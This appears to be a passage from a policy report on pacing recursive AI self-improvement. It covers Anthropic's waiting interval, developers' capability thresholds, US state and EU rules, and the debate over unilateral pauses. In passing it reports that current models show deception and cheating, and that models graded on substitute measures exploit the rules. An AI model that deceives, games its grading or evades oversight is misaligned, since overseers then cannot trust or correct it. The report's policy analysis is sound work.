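Anthropic is trying a minimum interval of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a longer wait, required by law, that would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

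The length of the wait makes a large difference. If users report a rare fault once every ten weeks on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of a report is 18% within 14 days, 58% within 60 and 72% within 90. These figures apply only if people are using the model during the wait. If the company keeps the model internal, it has to find the fault through its own tests.

For a developer with a five-week cycle and no overlap between rounds, a 14-day wait makes each cycle 40% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it more than three times as long. The real loss would be smaller, because work with older models could continue.

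That exception also weakens the gate, because an older model, or a new one that does not advance the frontier, could keep writing training data. According to Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments. A long chain of small models might never trigger a waiting period. Anthropic's rule does not mention generated data either, though it would seem to cover having a new model write training data meant to make its successor more capable.

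Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

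### Company frameworks and thresholds

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds in advance. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a model that crosses one needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards.

All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has one for a dramatic acceleration of its research, and Constantin reports that the company said this autumn that it had met this threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if for several months it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024.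 At "Critical", OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one threshold for a model that can substantially accelerate AI progress and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

These thresholds depend on what a model can do or how fast research moves, and none refers to generated training data, so a developer could greatly increase the generated share of its data without crossing one. 虎嗅网's July commentary similarly objects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes start from capabilities and catastrophic risks and don't control the separate steps of the loop.

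The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, is trying to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines the latter as a system improving its own architecture, training process or code, then using the better version to make further improvements. IST says there is no consensus on the level at which this should trigger monitoring or a pause, and finding such thresholds is one of the project's aims. In the first post in the project's series, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

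At least for inherited faults, it is more useful to draw the line by how training is configured than by what the model can do. A developer can check its records to see whether the same lineage writes, selects and grades the data. IST's definition, however, might count a lineage as routine if people design its training process, however many generations it has.

### What the law requires

In the United States, no federal law limits how fast a company may improve its models. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require such limits and place government evaluators inside companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

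Amodei wants Congress to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wants the law to block the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Three states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*,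 July 2026). These duties concern frameworks and incidents, but an auditor might still ask for lineage records, especially if a company's framework promised to keep them.

The European Union comes closer to requiring such a record. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data and the models that generated it. That is more than California's AB 2013 requires, but it reveals only the student's immediate teachers, not the models that taught them.

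### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei argues that extra time for alignment work is more valuable now than in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. Current models show these problems, so he believes another year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

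Häggström considers his plan far too weak. He calculates that even if six more generations separate today's models from a loss of control, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, also wants stronger measures. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), the institute's response to a joint statement by heads of state, calls for immediate limits on self-improvement.

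Some people want companies to stop even if nobody joins them. The writer Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and argued against it. According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he wants careful companies to keep the option of staying ahead and using their lead for safety work. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that safety measures are expensive and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power.

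Anthropic argued in its essay on self-improvement that a pause by one company would change which company leads but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. A joint pause would need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Each company would also have to verify that the others had stopped, which is hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. A round of fine-tuning on generated data would be even easier to hide, since it can use a tiny fraction of the computing power of pretraining.

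Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, rejects the premise that the careful companies should race. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's fallback and an openly nationalist race, since both assume one's own side is the good one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, places the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone.

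Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise: one company pauses first and resumes if the others don't follow. During the pause, its researchers would work on alignment and products. He also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

A simple calculation shows why the option to resume matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads, 20% if a careless one does and 5% if everyone pauses. A permanent lone pause lowers the risk only if the chance that others follow exceeds two thirds. If the company can resume with a smaller lead, at a risk of 11%, that chance need only exceed one sixth. If the careful company is no safer than its rival, any chance that others follow is enough for a pause to lower the risk. These numbers are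 invented, but they show that the two sides disagree mainly about how likely others are to follow and how much safer the careful companies are. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, also uses game theory to analyse the choice facing two parties, and argues that we do not yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

Others think the present checks and limits are enough for now. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) argues that physical limits, diminishing returns and the difficulty of verification hinder runaway improvement. It reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were almost fully autonomous, with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. People still set the direction or corrected the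 work in the rest.

This is a reasonable argument against an imminent explosion in capabilities, but a much weaker argument that generated data is safe. The figures describe code, and a person who corrects a training program may never read the examples it uses. The difficulty of verification may slow progress, but the same commentary also warns that models graded on substitute measures will exploit the rules and lose real ability. The goblin habit reached GPT-5.5 even though people were in charge of the training.
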